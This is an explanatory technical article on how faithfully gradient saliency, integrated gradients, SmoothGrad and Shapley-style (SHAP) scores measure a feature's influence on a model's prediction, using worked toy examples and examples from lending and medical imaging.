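# How faithfully do gradient saliency and Shapley-style scores measure a feature's influence on a prediction?

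## What does it mean for a score to capture a feature's influence?

A predictive model is a function, f, that takes a list of inputs, called features, and returns an output. The features might be an applicant's income and debts, or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The output for one particular set of inputs is a prediction, such as a probability of default. A deep neural network or a large collection of decision trees does so much arithmetic to produce its output that nobody can see by inspection which features mattered. Feature attribution methods give each feature a score, a number meant to show how much that feature mattered to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines the task as splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions. Scores of this kind are local, while global scores describe the model's behaviour over a whole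 population.

Two families of methods are widely used. Gradient saliency takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature, so a feature scores highly if changing it slightly would change the output a lot. A close relative, integrated gradients (IG), averages each derivative along a straight line from a baseline (a reference input that represents the absence of the features) to the actual input, then multiplies each average by the difference between the feature's actual and baseline values.

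Shapley-style scores come from game theory and treat features as players who join a team one at a time, each changing the output. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it makes over all possible joining orders. SHAP is the family of methods and software that applies Shapley values to model predictions.

People read both gradient saliency and Shapley-style scores as measures of influence. But "influence" can refer to several different quantities, and their values can differ even for a function simple enough to work out by hand.

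### Two features, either of which is enough

Let f(x1, x2) = min(x1 + x2, 1), which adds two features and caps the sum at 1. Take the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), so that removing a feature means setting it to 0. The output at (1, 1) is 1. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at min(0 + 1, 1) = 1, but removing both drops it to 0. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows a small neural network that behaves this way, as an example where changing one input at a time and taking gradients both give each feature a score of zero.

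Suppose an output of 1 means that a lender refuses a loan, x1 records a recent default, and x2 records debts above the lender's limit. Either is enough for a refusal, and this applicant has both. If the applicant wants to know whether paying down the debts would help, x2 should score zero, because the default would still lead to a refusal. But scores of zero for both features would make no sense to an auditor who wants to know what the refusal was based on, because the output went from 0 to 1 and the model has no other features that could have changed it.

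### Five meanings of influence

Both are right, but about different things. The table lists five meanings of "influence" and the score each gives x1 at (1, 1), with the features treated as ordinary numbers. Swapping x1 and x2 doesn't change the function, so x2 gets the same scores.

| Meaning of influence | What one computes | Score for x1 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a tiny change | Slope of the output in x1 | 0 |
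| Effect of a given larger change | Drop in the output after that change | 0 if x1 falls to 0.5; 0.5 if it falls to −0.5 |
| Effect of removing the feature alone | Drop in the output when x1 is absent and x2 stays | 0 |
| Average effect over groups of other features | Mean of what x1 adds with and without x2 | 0.5 |
| Contribution to accuracy | Rise in error when x1 is unavailable | Depends on the true outcomes |

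The slope is zero because the sum is 2, well above the cap, and a small change keeps it above the cap. Gradient saliency measures exactly this slope. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) explain in *Null importance* that if a function ignores a feature everywhere, its slope in that feature is zero at every point, but a zero slope at one point does not imply that the function ignores the feature everywhere. The function here uses the feature heavily at other points.

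Scoring a larger change requires specifying the change first. With x2 held at 1, the output stays at 1 until x1 drops below 0 and then falls one for one, so no single number describes the effect of changing x1 in both ranges.

Removing a feature is also a large change. It replaces the feature's value with a value, or a distribution of values, that represents not knowing the feature. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods are based on this operation. They write the score for removing feature i alone as u(D) − u(D \ {i}), where D is the full set of features and u(S) is the quantity of interest when only the features in S are available. In the example, this score is 1 − 1 = 0 for each feature. The formula misses the influence of features that can substitute for each other, because when one is removed, the other still produces the same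 result.

Averaging over groups avoids this problem by also counting what x1 adds when x2 is missing. x1 adds 1 when x2 is missing and 0 when x2 is present, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is one half. (IG also gives one half, but calculates it differently.) This divides the output fairly between two features with equal roles. But no removal from this applicant's file would change the output by one half. The change would be either 1 or 0, depending on what else is missing.

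Accuracy depends on the true outcome, which f does not contain. Suppose each feature is always 0 or 1 and the true outcome always matches f. If the two features always agree in the population, a new model without x1 can be just as accurate, because x2 carries the same information. If they instead behave like two independent coin flips, the best model without x1 has to guess whenever x2 is 0, so it is wrong in one case in four. Removing x1 therefore affects accuracy differently in the two populations, even though f is the same. A feature can also have a large effect on the output and reduce accuracy. If our applicant would have repaid the loan, then the default and the debts pushed the prediction the wrong way.

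Accuracy is one choice of what to measure, and Covert and colleagues treat how to summarise it as a separate choice. One can remove a single feature and measure the change in error, or average the feature's effect on the error over all groups of other features. Raskutti and colleagues use a chain of features to show that the two summaries can also disagree. X1 passes a noisy signal to X2, X2 to X3, and X3 to the outcome. A predictor that has X3 gains nothing from X1, so removing X1 alone does not reduce accuracy. But X1 still helps every group that lacks X3, so its Shapley score is not zero.

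The class of models considered also matters. In another of their examples, X2 is the square of X1 and the outcome equals X2. A linear model predicts poorly without X2, even though X2 contains no information that X1 lacks, while a more flexible model could predict the outcome from X1 alone.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) distinguishes sensitivity, meaning how far the output moves, from predictiveness, meaning how much a feature helps the model to be right. It classes all other local methods as measures of sensitivity. That is slightly too broad, since the catalogue by Covert and colleagues includes LossSHAP, which scores the features of a single prediction by their effect on its error. Most local scores do concern the output, however, so a user who relies on them to decide which data are worth collecting is mistaking sensitivity for predictiveness.

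Raskutti and colleagues conclude that researchers should benchmark two methods against each other only when they know that both target the same notion of relevance. By that rule, comparing gradient saliency with Shapley values on the running example can't show which is better, because the pair (0, 0) is correct for slopes but wrong for average effects.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Once we have chosen a meaning for influence, we still have to check whether the scores measure it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does to reach its prediction, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood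 the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

Measuring whether explanations make people better at their work doesn't show whether the scores capture a feature's influence either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible and distrust it when they look silly, so their decisions improve, even though the highlights are unrelated to the words the model used.

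*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some images come from a general hospital and others from a cancer centre, which prints a timestamp in the top-left corner. A much larger share of the cancer centre's patients have cancer, so the timestamp predicts the diagnosis and the network may learn to read it. Doctors would want an attribution map to expose this before anyone relied on the network. Suppose the network does read the timestamp, and two maps explain the same prediction. One highlights a shadow on the lung, and the other highlights a corner that looks empty. A radiologist who judges the maps by whether they make medical sense will prefer the first, even though the network used the timestamp in the corner. The hospital could then deploy a network that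 fails on images without the timestamp.

For this reason, Zhou and colleagues hold that agreement with human judgement supports only plausibility. They apply this point to SmoothGrad, a popular refinement of gradient saliency that averages the maps from several noisy copies of an image. The averaged map is cleaner and easier to read, but that does not establish that a correct map should be clean.

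Jacovi and Goldberg call for a graded standard of faithfulness that describes how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input space. Any explanation short enough for a person to read leaves out most of what the model does, so they expect that a determined critic can always find inputs on which a method fails. They also note that reading scores as a heat map assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently of one another. The running example violates this assumption because x1's contribution depends entirely on x2.

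Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) go further in *Beyond Faithfulness*, arguing that faithfulness is not a productive goal. They would replace it with nine dimensions, including how a method responds to changes in the input and in the model. They are right that the word has been used to mean too many things. But once a user specifies which of the five meanings they want, whether the scores match what the model does is a definite question again, and for a small function like the example, anyone can answer it by hand. It remains hard to answer for large models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a 2026 thesis, still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can only assess it through proxy tests that rest on different assumptions.

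### Explaining the model or explaining the world

A faithful score describes a model, but people often want to know about the world that produced the data. Raskutti and colleagues work through a simple case where the two differ. Let X1 and X2 be two copies of the same measurement, and let the outcome equal that measurement. One model predicts with X2 alone, and another predicts with the average of X1 and X2. They make identical predictions on every case that can occur. X1 has no influence in the first model and half the weight in the second, but this difference doesn't correspond to any fact about the world.

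A feature's influence on a model's prediction can also differ from its causal effect on the outcome. If X changes M and M changes the outcome, a model that has M as an input can ignore X entirely. A score of zero for X would then be faithful to the model, but it would not mean that X has no effect on the outcome.

In lending, the explanation needs to describe the model. US lenders must tell refused applicants the principal reasons, and the official interpretation published by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, says those reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It also puts faithfulness above plausibility. In a passage reproduced in the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), it says a lender must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The circular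 added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, along with the other documents covered in PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, but the interpretation it quoted remains.

A lender still has to choose which meaning of influence to use. For the applicant with both a default and excessive debts, a letter based on removing one feature at a time would give no reasons, while one based on average effects would give both. According to the circular, such letters are also meant to let people take steps to improve their credit. Average effects are misleading for that purpose, since an applicant who reads "half" beside the debts may pay them off and be refused again because of the default.

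Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested two versions of Shapley values on each kind of problem. Marginal removal replaces an absent feature with values drawn without regard to the features that are kept. Conditional removal uses values that are likely given the kept features, so a feature can receive credit through its correlation with others. For lending, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They then set up to ten of each applicant's features to the population average, in order of score. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the order came from marginal removal. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change that this test produces. It does confirm that scores that credit features for their correlations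 are a poor guide to changing a particular model's prediction.

In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, the ranking of the two methods reversed, and conditional removal did better than marginal removal. They took real gene-expression measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, picked at random from 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a Lasso, a regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. A biologist looking for the 40 genes cares little which one the regression kept. Conditional removal shares credit across the group, and it recovered more of the true genes at every position in the ranking. Changing the model could have a similar effect. When they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal removal also shared credit among those genes.

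## How are gradient saliency scores computed, and what do they measure?

Gradient saliency scores a feature by the slope of the model's output with respect to that feature, written ∂f/∂xi. The slopes for all the features form the gradient. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues proposed using the gradient of a class's probability to explain a single prediction. A positive slope means that a small increase in the feature raises the probability, and the size of the slope shows how fast the probability changes.

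One of their examples separates the flower Iris versicolor from two other iris species by the dimensions of its petals and sepals. The gradients showed petal size working in opposite directions. Iris setosa differs from versicolor because its petals are smaller, and Iris virginica because its petals are larger. A single global score for petal size would have hidden this. (The classifier took a vote among similar flowers and had no usable slope, so Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a smooth imitation of it. Strictly, the explanations describe the imitation.)

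A neural network is a chain of simple operations, and the slope of each one is easy to work out. Backpropagation goes back from the output to the inputs, multiplying the slopes along each route and adding the results where several routes reach the same input. One pass gives the slope of the output with respect to every feature. The most common non-linear operation is the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones.

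The running example, min(x1 + x2, 1), equals 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). At (0.2, 0.2), the ReLU's input is 0.6, so it is on and its slope is 1. Backpropagation to x1 multiplies the slopes −1, 1 and −1, giving a gradient of 1. At (1, 1), the ReLU's input is −1, so it is off. Its slope is then 0, which makes the gradient (0, 0).

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to networks that classify photographs. In a linear model, the weights show how much each pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image its class score is approximately w·I + b, where I is the list of pixel values, b is a constant and w is the gradient of the score at that image. A colour pixel has three gradient values, one each for red, green and blue, and Simonyan and colleagues mapped the largest absolute value. A bright spot on the map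 therefore marks a pixel where a small change would move the score, but it doesn't show whether the score would rise or fall.

### Three variations on the gradient

Several other scores use the same slopes but combine them differently. The table compares four scores on the running example at two inputs, with (0, 0) as the baseline x′. SmoothGrad's noise has a standard deviation of 0.15.

| Score | Formula for feature i | What it measures | x1 at (0.2, 0.2) | x1 at (1, 1) |
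|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xi at x | Effect of a tiny change, per unit | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | xi times ∂f/∂xi at x | Drop in the output if the feature went to zero and the slope never changed | 0.2 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | Mean of ∂f/∂xi over noisy copies of x | Typical slope near the input | about 1 | about 0 |
| Integrated gradients | (xi − x′i) times the mean of ∂f/∂xi on the line from x′ to x | Share of the output change when all features move together from baseline to input | 0.2 | 0.5 |

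Gradient × input is exact for a linear model, where a feature's weight times its value is what the feature adds to the total. For other models it is an estimate, which *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes as a first-order approximation of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate can be poor, as Shrikumar and colleagues show with a single ReLU that returns x − 10 when x is above 10 and 0 otherwise. When x is just above 10, the output is barely positive, but gradient × input gives x a score slightly above 10.

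Gradient × input scores also depend on what an input of zero represents. If black pixels have the value 0, they always score zero, so a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two digit classifiers with identical outputs, one taking pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Their plain gradients match, but gradient × input gives different maps for the two networks, and so does IG if its baseline is all zeros in both.

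Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average the gradients over n noisy copies of an image:

(1/n) Σ ∂f/∂xi (x + noise)

*SmoothGrad* recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little further change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies of an image. Some of these copies contain pixel values that no real image could have, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the noise that remains in SmoothGrad's maps to them.

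### Saturation and integrated gradients

The first three scores in the table are zero or nearly zero at (1, 1) because of saturation. The features have already pushed the output to its limit, so the function is flat around the input. SmoothGrad helps only if the noise moves some samples out of the flat region. With noise of 0.15 on each feature, about one sample in a million lands where the slope is 1. Raising the noise to 0.5 increases the score to only 0.08.

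Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with this. The formula is

IGi(x) = (xi − x′i) × ∫ ∂f/∂xi (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

In the running example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The features sum to 2α, which reaches 1 at α = 0.5, so the slope in each feature is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and each feature moves by 1, so each scores 0.5. The two scores add up to the whole change in the output, a property called completeness.

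A computer approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With five points, at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, only two fall where the slope is 1, so each feature scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 points the total is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of f(x) − f(x′), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly non-linear translation network. They advise users to always compare the two values and add points if they aren't close. This comparison checks the arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the baseline was sensible.

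IG scores also depend on moving all the features together along a straight line from the baseline to the input. One example from the same paper is the function min(x1, x2) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along this line x1 is smaller than x2, so the slope in x2 is 0, and IG gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. But setting x2 to 0 and leaving x1 alone would take the output from 1 to 0, so the model can still depend on a feature that IG scores as 0.

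### Why the maps look noisy

For photographs, plain gradient maps tend to be speckled, with bright pixels scattered over both the object and the background. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The speckle may be accurate because the network really depends on those scattered pixels, or the gradient may change so quickly between nearly identical images that its value at any one image means little. To support the second explanation, they gradually changed an image's pixel values in a random direction, by too little for a person to notice. The network classified every intermediate image correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel varied widely.

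The structure of deep ReLU networks can explain this behaviour. The gradient is a sum over all the routes from input to output on which every ReLU is on. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer, and that two typical inputs share half of those. The two inputs then share half of their active routes after one layer, a quarter after two, and 1/2^L after L layers. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the correlation between the gradients at the two inputs falls at the same rate. After ten layers it is about 0.001, and a plot of the gradient against the input resembles white noise. The correlation falls much more slowly in residual networks, where connections carry signals past layers unchanged. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling step, their formula for these networks gives a correlation of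 about 0.1 after 100 layers.

These results are for untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. Shattering probably contributes to the speckle in trained networks, but nobody has shown how much.

Either way, backpropagation calculates the slope correctly, and an accurate map of slopes will be speckled if the slope changes rapidly. SmoothGrad's cleaner maps show the average slope over a neighbourhood instead, which is more useful for some networks than others. *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, ranked 11 methods on several measures. SmoothGrad came first for eye scans on ResNet-50, a residual network, but last overall on ViT-Base, a transformer.

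### Changing the network instead of the method

Another way to get cleaner maps is to train a network whose gradient changes less as the input changes. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) analyze the simplest case, a one-layer network f(x) = H(w·x). If the input moves by a distance d, the gradient changes by at most d × ‖w‖² × the largest curvature of H, so small weights and low curvature keep the gradient stable.

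Adversarial training pushes networks in this direction. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small change to each training image, called an attack, that most increases the network's error, and the network learns from the altered images. Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training on three image datasets. They measured how concentrated the gradient maps were on a few pixels, using an index where 0 means an even spread. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, adversarial training raised the index from 0.49 to 0.68. On ImageNette, where the attacks were much weaker, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.53. Adversarial training also made the maps change less when the researchers added noise to the images.

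The maps got worse on relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's raw class scores. Lower is better, and it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Part of the rise may come from the measure itself, since it divides by the change in class scores, which adversarial training also reduces. Bhusal and colleagues then added a layer that blurs the network's internal features. This recovered some of the loss, but the ordinary networks still had the best output stability on all three datasets.

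Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 80.5%. The cleaner map describes a different network that makes different predictions, so it isn't evidence about which pixels the original network used and can't help someone audit a model already in service.

### Logits or probabilities?

A classifier usually computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and then converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function, pi = exp(zi) / Σ exp(zj). Baehrens and colleagues differentiated the probability, while Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit. Logits remain the common choice. For example, Sarpong and Commey define f as the logit whenever there are more than two classes.

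*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) points out a serious problem with using logit gradients as saliency scores, which is that they can change arbitrarily while the model's predicted probabilities stay the same. Adding any differentiable function g(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g. It also multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so every probability is unchanged for every input.

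Suppose a lender's model has a logit of 2x1 for refusal and 0 for approval. If we add 5x3 to both logits, where x3 is the day of the month on which the application arrived, the probability of refusal is still exp(2x1) / (exp(2x1) + 1), so the date has no effect on any decision. But the gradient of the refusal logit is 2 for x1 and 5 for x3, so the date appears to be the most important feature.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this on VGG19, an image classifier. After an alteration that left the probabilities unchanged, heat maps based on logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the image showed, while heat maps based on probabilities stayed the same. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that, even without deliberate tampering, two training runs could produce networks with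 the same probabilities around an input but very different logit gradients.

Simonyan and colleagues used logits because, when they generated images to maximise a class's score, they wanted to avoid raising its probability merely by lowering the scores of other classes. That makes sense for generating a typical image of a class. An explanation of a prediction, though, should count evidence against the other classes, because the prediction depends only on how the logits compare.

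Probabilities have their own drawback, saturation. With two classes, the gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.001 when p is 0.999, so for confident predictions all the slopes shrink towards zero and small disturbances can outweigh them. The log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), avoid both problems because adding g to every logit leaves them unchanged and they do not flatten out as p approaches 1. At any one input, the gradients of p and of the log odds differ only by a positive factor, so they rank the features identically.

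The choice of output matters more for IG, because that factor varies along the path and weights some parts of it more than others. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that IG-type methods did better with logits, while the performance of plain gradient methods fluctuated between the two. Readers need to know which output a study used to interpret its gradient scores.

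Switching to probabilities does not solve every problem. Srinivas and Fleuret also add a small, high-frequency ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss, which is minus the log of the probability. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. The shift in the logits changes a quantity that has no bearing on the prediction, whereas the ripple does change the slope of the probability, and the gradient measures that slope correctly. Even so, a correct slope may not show how the probability responds to input changes of any practical size.

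Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that logit gradients, though they can be arbitrary, often pick out the object in a picture because the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like, so that their gradients point towards more typical images. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a penalty that strengthens this tendency. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how well an ordinary network still classified the images. Maps from the specially trained network were better than the ordinary network's own gradients at identifying pixels the ordinary network could do without. Since a network's own gradients give its slopes exactly, replacing pixels must test something other than slopes.

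### The case for gradients

Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, give the strongest argument for the plain gradient. They require scores s to predict how the output changes when the features change by small amounts h:

f(x + h) = f(x) + h1s1 + … + hksk + error,

where the error must shrink faster than the size of h. They prove that if f is differentiable, exactly one set of scores meets this requirement, and it is the gradient. The proof is short. If a second set also met it, the difference between the two predictions would have to shrink faster than h, but that difference is proportional to h, so it must be zero.

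At (1, 1) in the running example, lowering x1 by 0.1 leaves the output at 1. The gradient, (0, 0), correctly predicts no change, while the IG scores of 0.5, treated as slopes, wrongly predict a fall of 0.05. Lowering both features to 0 reduces the output by 1. The IG scores predict this fall exactly, but the gradient predicts no change.

The theorem is sound, but it requires scores to predict the effect of tiny changes, which is almost the definition of a derivative. Accepting that requirement already amounts to choosing the gradient. Someone who wants to know what a feature contributed compared with its absence has no reason to accept it.

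Gradient saliency also needs a differentiable model and continuous features. A ReLU network has kinks where no gradient exists, such as the line x1 + x2 = 1 in the example. The output of a decision tree moves in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. A feature such as "has defaulted" is either 0 or 1 and can't change by a small amount. The scores also depend on units, so recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars makes its slope 1,000 times larger and can move it to the top of the ranking.

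Potyka and colleagues say that the guarantee holds only for small changes. They give a model whose output rises with x², as when a health risk grows with any departure from a normal value. At x = −0.5 the slope is negative, so a small increase in x lowers the output, but an increase all the way to 1 raises it. If the output only rises or only falls as a feature increases, a non-zero slope gives the right direction for changes of any size, though still not the amount.

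Their reply to the problem of zero gradients is less convincing. They note that a slope can be zero where a feature's effect switches from negative to positive, and that in a smooth model the slopes nearby will also be small. This answers the problem for turning points but not for saturation, where the flat region can be wide and the feature may have had its full effect on the prediction before its value reached that region.

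Potyka and colleagues also tested the scores on logistic regression, whose weights are known, using data on banknotes, diabetes and breast cancer. The rank correlation with the weights was 1.000 on all three datasets for gradient scores, and −0.073, 0.166 and 0.272 for SHAP. They conclude that SHAP misses the model's true behaviour, but the two scores measure different things. The gradient of a logistic regression is its weights times a positive number, so it must rank features as the weights do. A Shapley-style score for a linear model is roughly the weight times the feature's distance from its average, so a low correlation with the weights should be expected. For example, if a feature has a positive weight, its score is negative for a patient whose value is below average.

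## How are Shapley-style scores computed, and what do they measure?

Lloyd Shapley defined the Shapley value in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a team earns among its members. In a coalition game, a set N of n players can form any team, or coalition, S, and a value function v(S) gives the amount S earns. To explain a prediction, researchers treat the features as players and let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known.

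The running example, min(x1 + x2, 1) at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), has two features and therefore four coalitions.

| Features present | Input to the model | Output, v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| x2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | (1, 1) | 1 |

Whichever feature joins first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5, as before.

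For any number of features, the formula is

φi = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain feature i. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the share of all n! orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

With two features, both shares are 1/2. With three, the shares are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for the pair. Suppose the lender refuses people with a default or high debts, but only if the loan is unsecured (x3). For an applicant with all three features, x3 adds 1 to {x1}, {x2} and {x1, x2}, so it scores 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. The default adds 1 only to {x3}, because in every other coalition either the loan counts as secured or the debts already cause a refusal. The default therefore scores 1/6, as do the debts. The scores sum to 1, the whole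 change in the output, because the steps in every order add up to v(N) − v(∅).

### From game theory to model explanations

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, begin with an example nearly identical to the running one. (1 OR 1) still equals 1 if either 1 is hidden, so hiding one feature at a time makes both seem irrelevant. They address this by considering every subset of the features.

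When a feature is absent, this method averages the model's output over all the values the feature could take, treating each as equally likely. The expected answer to the puzzle is therefore 3/4 when both values are hidden and 1 when at least one is visible. The two values split this change of 1/4 equally, so each scores 1/8. The running example is the same function when its inputs are 0 or 1, but its scores are four times as large because it counts an absent feature as 0. The Shapley formula takes v as given, so the scores depend on the rule for absent features used to define v.

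Štrumbelj and Kononenko also show how the Shapley value treats features that overlap. Each value in the puzzle adds 1/4 by itself, and the two together also add 1/4, which is 1/4 less than the sum of their separate effects. This difference of −1/4 is their interaction. The Shapley value splits it equally between them, so each gets 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8.

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick (2016) set out to identify which inputs a decision system uses when the inputs are correlated. They imagine a moving company whose hiring system receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift weights. An analyst replaces every woman's recorded gender with a random value, and the number of women hired does not change. Doing the same with lifting ability raises that number by 20%. Lifting ability therefore influences how many women the system hires and gender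 does not, even though gender is correlated with the system's decisions. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) is the difference that such a replacement makes to a quantity of interest, which can be one person's result, a group's success rate or the gap between two groups.

Replacing one feature at a time often has no effect on a prediction. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single feature had any influence on the classification. They therefore replaced sets of features together, measured how much each feature added to the effect of a set, and averaged these amounts with Shapley's weights.

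Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They noticed that six existing methods all describe a prediction as a sum, φ0 + Σ φi zi, where zi is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They proposed using Shapley values for the φi, with v(S) defined as the model's expected output given the values of the features in S (conditional removal). Because this is hard to compute, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, which turns it into marginal removal. Two sets of SHAP scores can therefore be Shapley values of different games.

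Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with people's own explanations of simple models. In one model, a sickness score is 5 if a patient has a fever or a cough but not both, 2 if the patient has both, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with both, the first symptom added raises the score by 5 and the second lowers it by 3. Averaged over both orders, each symptom has a Shapley value of (5 − 3)/2 = 1. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods, which is evidence that people find this division natural. But a reader who sees +1 beside "cough" may assume that curing the cough would lower the score, when the score would actually rise from 2 to 5.

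### Estimating the average from a sample

A model with n features has 2^n coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features. A vision transformer, a type of image classifier, commonly splits an image into 196 patches, which gives about 10^59 coalitions. Computing v(S) for a single coalition can also take many runs of the model if the rule for absent features averages over many replacement values.

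One way to save time is to leave out most coalitions. *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation* (Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues, 2021) either sets a maximum coalition size or considers only groups of related features. These shortcuts change what the scores measure. At the lowest size limit, each feature's score is what it adds on its own. In the running example, the scores are 1 and 1, which add up to twice the actual change in the output.

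Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead estimate the full average by random sampling. To score feature i, their algorithm draws a random order of the features and a random replacement input. It then builds two inputs in which the features before i in the order keep their actual values and those after i take the replacement values. Feature i has its actual value in one input and its replacement value in the other. The difference between the model's outputs on these two inputs is one sample, and the score is the mean of many samples.

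In the worst case, the algorithm needs about 65,000 samples per feature for a 99% chance of getting within 0.01 of the exact value, however many features there are. Štrumbelj and Kononenko found that about 1,000 were enough for a reasonably low error on small problems. But an error of 0.01 can be large relative to the scores for an image. If 196 patches together raise a probability by 0.98, the average patch scores 0.005, so an error of 0.01 would be twice the average score.

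Other versions of the algorithm follow each order from the first feature to the last, which scores all the features at once. Their scores always add up to the right total, even after a single order. In the running example, one order gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), which both sum to 1 even though each feature's score is off by 0.5. Comparing the total with the change in output is a useful check on the arithmetic for IG, but it can't detect sampling error for these algorithms.

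Evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, which contains all the other features, reduces the error. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, [v(S) − v(N \ S)]/2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(N \ S)]/2. The even part is the same for a coalition and its complement. Whatever feature i adds to the even part when it joins S, it takes away when it joins the other features outside S, and the two cases have equal weight in the Shapley formula. The even part therefore contributes nothing to the score, and subtracting the two evaluations in each pair removes it. In the running example, pairing an order with its reverse gives exactly 0.5 for each feature.

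KernelSHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee introduced, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the scores φ that make the sum φ0 + Σ φi zi match v(S) as closely as possible over all coalitions. It weights the squared error for each coalition by

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, the weight is 1/4 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/8 for coalitions of two. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the sum to match both exactly. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights the best-fitting scores are the Shapley values.

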